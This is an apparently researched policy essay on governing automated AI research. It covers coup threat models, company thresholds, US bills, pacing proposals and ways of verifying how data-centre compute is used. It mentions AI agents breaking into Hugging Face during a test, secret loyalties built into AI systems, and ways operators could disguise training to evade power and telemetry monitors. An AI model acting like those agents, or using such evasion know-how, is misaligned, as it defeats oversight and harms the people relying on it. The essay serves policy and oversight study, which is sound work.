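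*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep for themselves the best AI for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

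Stix and colleagues describe a more gradual version, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of a new model, perhaps for ordinary business at first. Over time they use it to produce persuasive material and exploit other people's psychological weaknesses. Because they need few helpers, fewer people can object and fewer documents can leak. Regulators and trade unions would also have less influence over a company whose workforce was mostly AI.

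Fist and colleagues call the risks from concentrated power speculative, but note that companies have abused great power before. One of their examples is United Fruit, whose lobbying and public relations they blame for a coup in Guatemala in the 1950s. But the American government carried out that coup, so the example also shows how much even a powerful company needed a state.

For now, a leading laboratory would struggle to plan an AI-enabled coup in secret because so many people work there. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. A company that relied on a few dozen people and millions of AI systems doing research would have far fewer potential dissenters. There is still much less evidence for the danger of a coup than for failures of oversight, which companies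 have already reported.

A government could not remove the danger just by taking over the leading laboratory. If only the president's staff could use or inspect its models, the executive branch would have the same exclusive access that is worrying in a company. Legislators and courts would need enough information to object. But sharing that information more widely would make it easier for foreign spies to steal, so the government would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of abuse.

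### Harm to patients

Sector use can do serious harm too, and some of that harm is much less speculative than an intelligence explosion. A patient can die because a tool misses a tumour on an X-ray, even if AI research never speeds up again. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which it said may introduce risks that other software does not (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health-care providers and device companies had sent hundreds of responses by early November.

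Medical devices powered by generative AI can accept open-ended questions and give varying answers, which makes them hard to test fully in advance. Some patients may not recognize a wrong answer and may act on it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It has also suggested evaluating the devices somewhat as the medical profession evaluates and credentials doctors. The FDA has adopted neither idea, but under the first, patients would encounter more of a device's faults before the regulator did.

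A government would be unwise to neglect AI in hospitals in order to oversee AI laboratories, but the two need different methods. A hospital can compare an AI tool's reports with what happens to its patients and stop using the tool if it performs badly, whereas nobody outside a laboratory can make that comparison for a model they don't know exists.

Problems inside an AI laboratory can also affect hospitals. A medical device may change after it goes on sale because its maker has updated the general model it runs on. The FDA can ask the maker to show that the device still works, but both may be unaware of how much of the new model's development was checked by people.

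## How laws, company policies and proposals draw the line

A government learns about a model inside a laboratory mainly when someone has a duty to report it, and every such duty needs a trigger. Lawmakers and companies have based triggers on what a model can do, what people use it for, how much compute or money went into it, and what effects it has had. The choice of trigger determines whether a rule covers an acceleration program, a hospital's note-taking software, both or neither.

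### What companies have promised

Three leading developers have put thresholds for AI research into their safety policies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "high" level when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the "critical" level when it can fully automate AI research. The two signs OpenAI named for this are an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists and a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace that lasts several months.

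Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set a lower threshold at a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, and an upper one at a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one threshold for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, and another for a model whose use had already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

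Most of these thresholds are based on capability, so a developer can test for them before it uses a model. Thresholds based on effect can be confirmed only after the work has sped up. At five times the old pace, a company that waited three months for confirmation would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress. Whether a company has crossed a threshold also depends heavily on the wording. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, a company in that position would find it hard to deny crossing a threshold worded like Google DeepMind's second one, but it would be well short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's.

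These policies cover models that a company uses only internally, where most laws are weakest. But each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold. All three can also rewrite their policies, and do so from time to time, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

### Laws that count operations

Existing laws mostly start with a model's scale. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or basic calculations. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the act's requirements. Companies that sign it agree to assess dangers such as loss of control. The act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that the company never releases.

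California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is largely similar. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internally deployed models, as Fist and colleagues note, but neither sets specific requirements for automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. SB 53 does protect employees who report automated research that they reasonably believe is illegal or creates a catastrophic danger.

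Chan and colleagues similarly argue that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside a company or don't specify which indicators the company must report. Two laboratories with equally large models would therefore have the same duties, even if AI agents did most of the research at only one of them.

Faster software progress also makes a scale threshold less effective. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained with about a ninth of that in two years, and its developer might fall outside the rule. At ten times that pace, the same reduction would take about ten weeks. The leading laboratories would probably keep using all the compute they had, so the rule would still cover them, but it would miss more and more of their less advanced competitors.

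In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over industry, to obtain private information of this kind from developers of leading models. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it.

### Bills before Congress

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, is the most direct attempt to address automated AI research in American law. As Fist and colleagues describe it, the bill would require developers to report certain models, even those they use only internally. These include any model that, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and engineering.

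This is a capability trigger, and its scope depends largely on the word "unprompted". On a strict reading, an agent has been prompted if a researcher tells it to make training code run faster, so a laboratory could run thousands of such agents without having to file a report. If the word only means that nobody guided the agent through each step, the bill would cover much of what the leading laboratories already do.

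The FRONTIER Act takes a broader approach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Larger developers have more duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer would have to publish how it reviews risk assessments before it deploys a model internally. It would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports with a "summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use", and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

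The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work, including internal use, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power could in principle stop an acceleration program. But doubling the pace of research would not by itself meet that standard, and the Secretary would depend largely on the developer's own reports for evidence of a more serious danger.

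Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, so it is not yet publicly known how the bill would define recursive self-improvement.

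The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, draws the line in the wrong place for this purpose. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that the company offers to others, and that it excludes incidents during structured testing. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would not cover that breach, both because it began in a test and because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

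Other proposals would impose bans rather than require reports. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, access secured systems without permission and resist being shut down. Ordinary coding agents might already count if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a system had to meet all of them, the ban might come too late to slow an acceleration program. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

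| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main trigger | Does it reach internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies (2025 wording) | Company policy | Capability, sometimes effect | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Scale | Unclear if the model never reaches the market |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Scale | Yes, but nothing specific to automated research |
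| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Scale | Yes, but nothing specific to automated research |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, introduced in June | Capability | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, being rewritten | Scale; imminent risk for emergency orders | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, in committee | Scale and sales, then an incident | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, introduced in September | Capability | Yes, through the pause on development |

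None of these rules depends mainly on how much of a developer's research AI does and how much compute the developer devotes to that research. This omission is serious because using AI for research at scale best distinguishes an acceleration program from AI for general use. The audits in Trahan's rewrite might correct this.

Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. It had passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

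### A threshold and a change of work

Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, propose that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and talent out of that research. The developer could shift those resources to running existing models for more customers and building new applications, or to research that made further automation safer. This safety research includes work on safer models and on better defences for society, for example against cyberattacks.

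This is their version of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. They do not think automation has gone far enough to justify it yet. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Department of Commerce, to write guidelines now so that officials would not have to improvise during a crisis. The guidelines would state how much human oversight automated research needs, which lines of research carry less risk, and how a company could move its staff and chips without ruining its business. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider a reallocation, but it would not happen automatically.

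Their sample thresholds differ widely in kind. One is a rate of improvement from one model to the next. Another is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. A third is someone using an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with fairly cheap commercial equipment. A fourth is a series of incidents in which misbehaving AI causes more than a set amount of harm.

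The proposal has a political advantage because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a threshold. The rule would apply only if progress became four times as fast, so people who expect compute shortages to prevent that should not object, and people who expect an intelligence explosion would get a limit before it is too late. Fist and colleagues also argue that without a plan, public alarm could lead to a cruder measure, such as the ban on new data centres that some members of Congress have proposed. Such a ban would hold back the use of AI in hospitals as well as the work of AI laboratories.

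### The laboratory crosses the threshold

Suppose a laboratory gives 50 per cent of its compute to customers, 40 per cent to capability research done mostly by AI, and 10 per cent to safety research. The government has set a threshold at four times today's pace of improvement, and the laboratory crosses it. The laboratory agrees to halve the compute it uses for capability research and split the freed compute equally between customers and safety research, raising their shares to 60 and 20 per cent.

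The hospital keeps its note-taking software and may pay less for it. If research output falls in proportion to compute, the laboratory's models still improve twice as fast as models do today. This agrees with Fist and colleagues' claim that paced research could still be much faster than research is now.

But the limit would soon have less effect. If software becomes three times as efficient each year at today's pace, at twice that pace its efficiency doubles in less than four months. The laboratory could then run as many AI researchers on 20 per cent of its chips as it used to run on 40 per cent. A shortage of hardware for large experiments might still slow it down, but otherwise it would return to the threshold. The government would have to keep cutting the laboratory's share of chips or limit the rate of progress directly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*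 includes the second option, a cap on how far capabilities may increase within a given period.

Compute that a laboratory shifts to customers may also end up running another laboratory's automated AI research. The first laboratory would have obeyed the rule, but the acceleration would continue at the second. A reallocation rule therefore has to set conditions on what large customers do with the compute or apply to all leading developers at once.

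Wider use is also the wrong remedy when a laboratory crosses some of the sample thresholds. It makes sense if the problem is the pace of research, because existing models are no more dangerous than before. But if a new model can break common encryption, using more compute to serve it to the public could spread the danger. The laboratory would have to offer customers an older or restricted model while it put the freed resources into defences. Crossing such a threshold is also weak evidence of automation, since a laboratory staffed entirely by people could cross it too.

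Incentives may also be too weak. Chan and colleagues suggest steering AI development with tax breaks, prizes, grants of compute and promises to buy useful products. These could attract a company that was undecided about its next project, but they would have to be enormous to persuade one that expected its research to put it permanently ahead of all its rivals. In that case, the government would probably need legal powers. Fist and colleagues think the government could already enforce limits at home by threatening legal action, but that limiting only American companies might put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

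Chan and colleagues warn that those powers, in a badly designed system, could let a government slow every company except a favourite. This is plausible, since in November President Trump pressed the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned in a scandal, and Lau and colleagues report that it did. Two of Fist and colleagues' criteria for any policy address this risk. The policy should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. They also want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the leading companies. That would improve the government's judgment, but it would not make CAISI independent of a president who wanted to help one company.

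Despite these faults, the proposal is more practical than a ban on capable models, because it does not restrict general-use AI and it gives the laboratory other work to do. It would work better with a trigger based on the pace and extent of automated research, and with separate rules for models that are dangerous in themselves.

### Who wants to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from employees of leading AI companies, calls for the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Fist and colleagues observe that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims. In a shorter version of the argument, Fist and Khan add that OpenAI and Anthropic posted official messages of support, and that Sam Altman said the same day that developers might have to pace AI.

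Dario Amodei's September essay went further by proposing to slow the improvement of the best models, which would limit general capability development as well as automated research. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. In the article, Connor Martin, a fellow at the council, says he thinks many in the industry would rather slow development than pause it because they believe somebody will eventually build the technology anyway. A delay could at least give people time to prepare safeguards.

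Martin also explains why agreement between the companies may not lead to action. Each fears that its rivals would take advantage if it slowed down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a financial reason to keep going, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. An executive can therefore sincerely want a slowdown while her company continues at full speed. Companies' support for a slowdown is good evidence that they would accept a common rule, but not that they will act without one.

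The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel (2026) cites and supports this call in *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Brakel also wants governments to invest in ways to verify a future agreement that includes the United States and China.

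Brakel was replying to "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by several heads of state in September. He welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognized that companies could not manage the risks of AI alone, and he described a call by world leaders for an international governance institution as an excellent first step. But he thought more was needed, and he warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability in return for their cooperation. An institution could take years to set up, whereas Türk demands pressure on companies now. To act on Türk's demand, officials would still have to decide how much use of AI in research is too much, because nearly every leading developer already uses it.

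The most powerful opponent of new limits is President Trump. In Shenzhen in November he called AI almost entirely positive but said it had some negative aspects that required care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Preserving that leadership is a real objection to any limit that binds only American companies, but a weaker one to a limit that also binds China.

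Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Delaying releases case by case can protect the public from a faulty product, but it does much less to limit automated research, because the company can still use the unreleased model to develop the next one.

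Opponents of slowing AI also have a strong argument, which is that slowing it would delay its benefits. Fist and colleagues, who want the option to slow it, accept that more advanced AI could bring cures for diseases and faster economic growth, and that slowing it should not be a casual decision. If the feared acceleration never comes, patients will have waited longer for nothing. This is a reason to apply limits only after there is good evidence of danger, and to collect that evidence early.

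### What governments have agreed

In the United States, the main agreement between the government and the companies is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. An auditor with access to internal research could tell a company's directors a good deal about an acceleration program, but none of these measures by itself limits how fast the company may develop AI.

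Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange in November.

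Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Testing before release would be useful for products, but it would not cover a research model that its developer never released.

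Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the English version of the Chinese state news agency's report, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's rejection of global rules the same day. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled then.

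The clearest result was an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said afterwards the two presidents had reached, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule covers one use of finished systems, so either country could follow it while AI took over all the research in its laboratories. AsiaOne's account mentions no limit on automated research. It also mentions no formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place in the form the two governments had announced.

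Fist and colleagues had recommended using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. The American government has so far put more effort into controlling hardware. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. This kind of control can slow a Chinese acceleration program, but it applies whatever the chips are running, so it can also hold back a Chinese company that wants them for medical software. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

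## Whether inspectors could tell the two uses apart

A government could limit acceleration programs without also holding back medical software only if someone could check what a developer's chips were doing. Fist and colleagues warn that without better ways to check, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

Inspectors would have difficulty telling the two uses apart because both can run on the same chips and even use the same model. A model generates text one word fragment at a time, whether it is drafting a clinical note or writing training code. The two uses differ in what the work is for and where the results go.

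Suppose a developer runs a data centre with 100,000 chips and declares that it uses 70 per cent of its compute for customers and 30 per cent for research. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer has no other chips, that customers get 70,000 chips' worth of work, and that the customers are not doing AI research themselves. If another AI laboratory bought a tenth of the customer compute for experiments, 37 per cent of the data centre's work would be AI research, even though the developer had declared its own share correctly.

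*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research on them progresses substantially.

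### How much a power meter can confirm

Counting the chips at a known site is fairly simple. Inspectors could then meter its electricity, because every calculation uses energy and an operator can't forge the reading of a meter it doesn't control. But energy use is only a rough measure of how much computing the chips have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on Nvidia A100 chips in which the most energy-intensive calculations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

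They then calculated how much undeclared work could be going on even when a power reading looks normal. The table applies their percentages to the 100,000 chips, although they tested individual chips rather than a whole data centre. Each row adds to what the inspectors know or assume in the row above.

| What inspectors know or assume | Undeclared work they cannot rule out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
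| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity | More than the whole data centre |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on their own chips | 34% | 34,000 chips |
| Any undeclared work resembles the AI models in the tests | 7.1% | 7,100 chips |
| Power use apart from the calculations stays within a narrower range | 5.9% | 5,900 chips |

The first figure is above 100 per cent because some kinds of calculation run faster than the declared kind. The figures are worst cases, but in one test undeclared work equal to 41 per cent of a chip's capacity passed the check. For every row after the first, inspectors also need to know the chips' clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use.

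Even with the best figure, the research share could be between 30 and about 36 per cent. That might be accurate enough for a rule about the overall split, but 5,900 chips can do a lot of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to come up with about half of the new methods in two well-known models. Testing such methods at full scale takes far more hardware. A meter could therefore help limit the size of an acceleration program, but it could not rule out AI research.

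### Training is not the same as research

Most of the prototypes from 2026 try to distinguish training a model from running one. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used 930 five-second samples of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip to separate training, running and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chips themselves and included 59 workloads that the researchers had disguised as something other than training.

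*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari's method was 98 per cent accurate overall but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. The paper's own method needs only one meter for the whole building. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm.

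In simulations, this method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute samples, which would be about three a day at one site. When it used a whole day's readings, its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent and it still caught at least 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

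Even a perfect version of these tools would answer the wrong question, because both customers and researchers train models and run them.

| | For customers | For AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | Drafting clinical notes | Agents writing and checking training code |
| Training a model | Adapting a model to a hospital's records | Testing a new training method |

The tools can distinguish chips that run models from chips that train them (the rows of this table), but the developer's declaration divides chips between customers and research (the columns). Suppose that 65,000 of the customer chips run models and 5,000 train them, while 20,000 of the research chips run agents and 10,000 train models. Inspectors would find 85,000 chips running models and 15,000 training them. They would find the same totals if the developer had moved 20,000 chips from customers to research agents, which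 would raise the research share from 30 to 50 per cent.

This problem gets worse as research becomes more automated. Most of a laboratory's research compute goes to experiments when people do the research. As agents take over the work, more of that compute goes to running models, which is also what customers mostly pay for.

### Comparing the work with the declaration

Inspectors could instead check whether the chips are doing the work the developer declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that one H200 chip drew during permitted work and flagged any current that looked different. The method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

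One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if each of the 70,000 customer chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive nearly 8,000 an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips. They would also need a recording of every kind of permitted work. If the recordings are incomplete, the monitor may raise constant alarms or, worse, miss training without any warning. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

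The test used a small model on one chip, and a data centre that serves many models would have much more to record. The method would probably also miss the most important case, an agent that writes training code. Such an agent generates text just as a customer's model does, so the current it draws could match the recording of permitted work.

The developer's accounts are more direct evidence. In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues say leading companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan ahead. The hard part is sorting that compute into categories such as experiments, internal agents and serving customers.

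Inspectors could compare those accounts with invoices and network traffic. Customers' requests enter the data centre and answers leave it, whereas much of the research can stay inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Such a record could help show whether customers received roughly 70,000 chips' worth of answers. It would not show whether a customer was a hospital or an AI laboratory, and the proposal leaves it to other methods to determine whether declared work complies with a rule.

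Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of jobs to see whether the results match, much as tax authorities audit a few returns. If 2 per cent of customer jobs did not match the declaration, a sample of 200 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 0.1 per cent did not match, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Spot checks are therefore good at finding large discrepancies, which matter most if the concern is large-scale research. Re-running a job can confirm which model produced an answer, but not why somebody wanted it.

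### Finding AI research among the customers

Inspectors need to know what customers' work contains to find out what it is for. AI companies already screen customers' requests automatically for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could also screen for AI research without much trouble. Proving to outsiders that the screening covered every job would be much harder.

Screening would often make errors because code for training a model looks much like other code. Suppose customers send 10 million jobs a day, 1 per cent of them for AI research, and screening catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95,000 research jobs and 99,000 others, so slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong.

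Adding up the flags for each customer would give a clearer answer. With the same error rates, a hospital that sent 10,000 jobs would get about 100 flags, while an AI laboratory that sent 10,000 research jobs would get 9,500. Because an acceleration program is large by definition, inspectors could focus on the biggest customers and ask those with many flags to declare their own work. That would leave the payroll programmer alone and address the main weakness of a rule that covers only how the seller divides its compute.

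The developer's own 30 per cent is harder to assess if the rule treats safety research more leniently. Fist and colleagues mention a possible agreement that would allow reinforcement learning only if its aim is to align models better with what people intend, and they say this may be impossible to verify even in principle. An inspector who reads every line of the code still has to guess the motive. A government would do better to limit something inspectors can observe, such as the compute that agents and experiments use, and to exempt safety projects only after reviewing them one by one.

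### Auditors, whistleblowers and spies

A person inside the company can ask what the chips are being used for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests placing auditors in AI companies in the same way. In the example, an auditor could read research plans and ask why one customer account used 7,000 chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require evaluations by accredited private auditors or public bodies. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a good deal this way, although METR had the company's cooperation.

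Employees know even more than auditors. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Paying whistleblowers may help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

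As an acceleration program succeeds, fewer people know what the laboratory is doing, so this source of evidence weakens. But inspectors could monitor AI agents much more closely than they could monitor employees, and Scher notes that this would raise fewer legal and moral objections. For instance, inspectors could have another AI system read all the code that research agents write and report only possible violations.

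Auditing and monitoring the declared site would not help if the developer had a second data centre that the inspectors didn't know about. Scher considers secret sites the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research with few or no people, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find them. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records to look for large foreign stocks of chips. Agencies can do this without the other country's consent, but Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders find such evidence hard to check, so it may not persuade a third country that a violation occurred.

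### Evidence and secrecy

More convincing evidence usually exposes more secrets. Power meter readings reveal very little about a hospital's patients or a laboratory's training methods, but inspectors can't confirm much with them either. An inspector who could read every request and every line of code could answer most questions about the 70/30 split, but would also see medical records, valuable research and perhaps a military customer's plans.

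How serious this is depends on who the inspector works for. A company might show its code to a domestic regulator that has a legal duty to keep it confidential, but neither the United States nor China would readily show such code to the other's inspectors, who could take the methods back to their own country. Security features built into the chips could give inspectors the fullest view of what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues warn that one side may not trust the other's suppliers, and that operators may have to replace existing chips.

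One possible compromise is an AI inspector, like the one suggested for MAIM, that would report only whether the developer had complied. In Fist and colleagues' version, the inspector would then erase its memory. Both sides would have to trust the system. Fist and colleagues expect a constant contest between those who build such inspectors and those who try to fool them, and they recommend combining several methods and checking whether the results agree.

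Baker and colleagues would also limit inspections to operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A hospital running a model on a few dozen of its own chips would be exempt. This protects ordinary users, but inspectors would be somewhat less certain of catching early-stage research, which can fit on a similar number of chips. Scher adds that governments could misuse the power to inspect research, either for political repression or to suppress legitimate work, which is another reason to keep that power narrow.

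These methods need much more testing before a treaty could depend on them. Even by Fist and colleagues' optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. They propose a consortium of government and industry to build test clusters and a pilot data centre. The consortium could also run a competition in which teams do real AI work under mock agreements, with prizes for teams that break an agreement without getting caught and for teams that prove a rival has broken one. They admit that no competition would match the efforts of a national intelligence service, but it would improve considerably on existing tests, which mostly involve one chip or a simulation.

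### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert civil material to weapons. Baker and colleagues based their framework on one the IAEA uses, and several of the agency's practices would suit AI. Its inspectors investigate anomalies before they accuse anyone, and Kimpson proposes treating alarms from AI chips the same way. The agency also leaves enforcement to governments, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council.

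The comparison with nuclear inspections fails on the most important point, which is how inspectors tell the two uses apart. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. An inspector can measure the difference in a sample, and can weigh a stock of uranium to see whether any is missing. A chip's power use and temperature don't show whether a calculation is research. Computing also leaves nothing to weigh afterwards, so inspectors have to rely on records made at the time.

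Secrecy is also a greater obstacle than it is when inspectors weigh uranium, because someone who reads training code may learn the method. Warheads are a closer parallel, since their designs are secret. One proposal is to compare each warhead with a recorded template without revealing the design. Kimpson notes that the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. Inspectors who record a chip's permitted work would have the same difficulty.

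AI programs can also change faster than nuclear programs. A developer could switch chips from serving customers to research within hours. If research ran at ten times today's pace, an inspector who visited once a month could miss ten months' worth of progress between visits. Monitoring would have to be continuous, whereas much of the value of a nuclear inspection comes from the material still being there to measure.

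Inspectors of AI would have some advantages, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. But access would depend on politics. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, and the country cannot refuse, yet Scher notes that no country has ever requested such an inspection.
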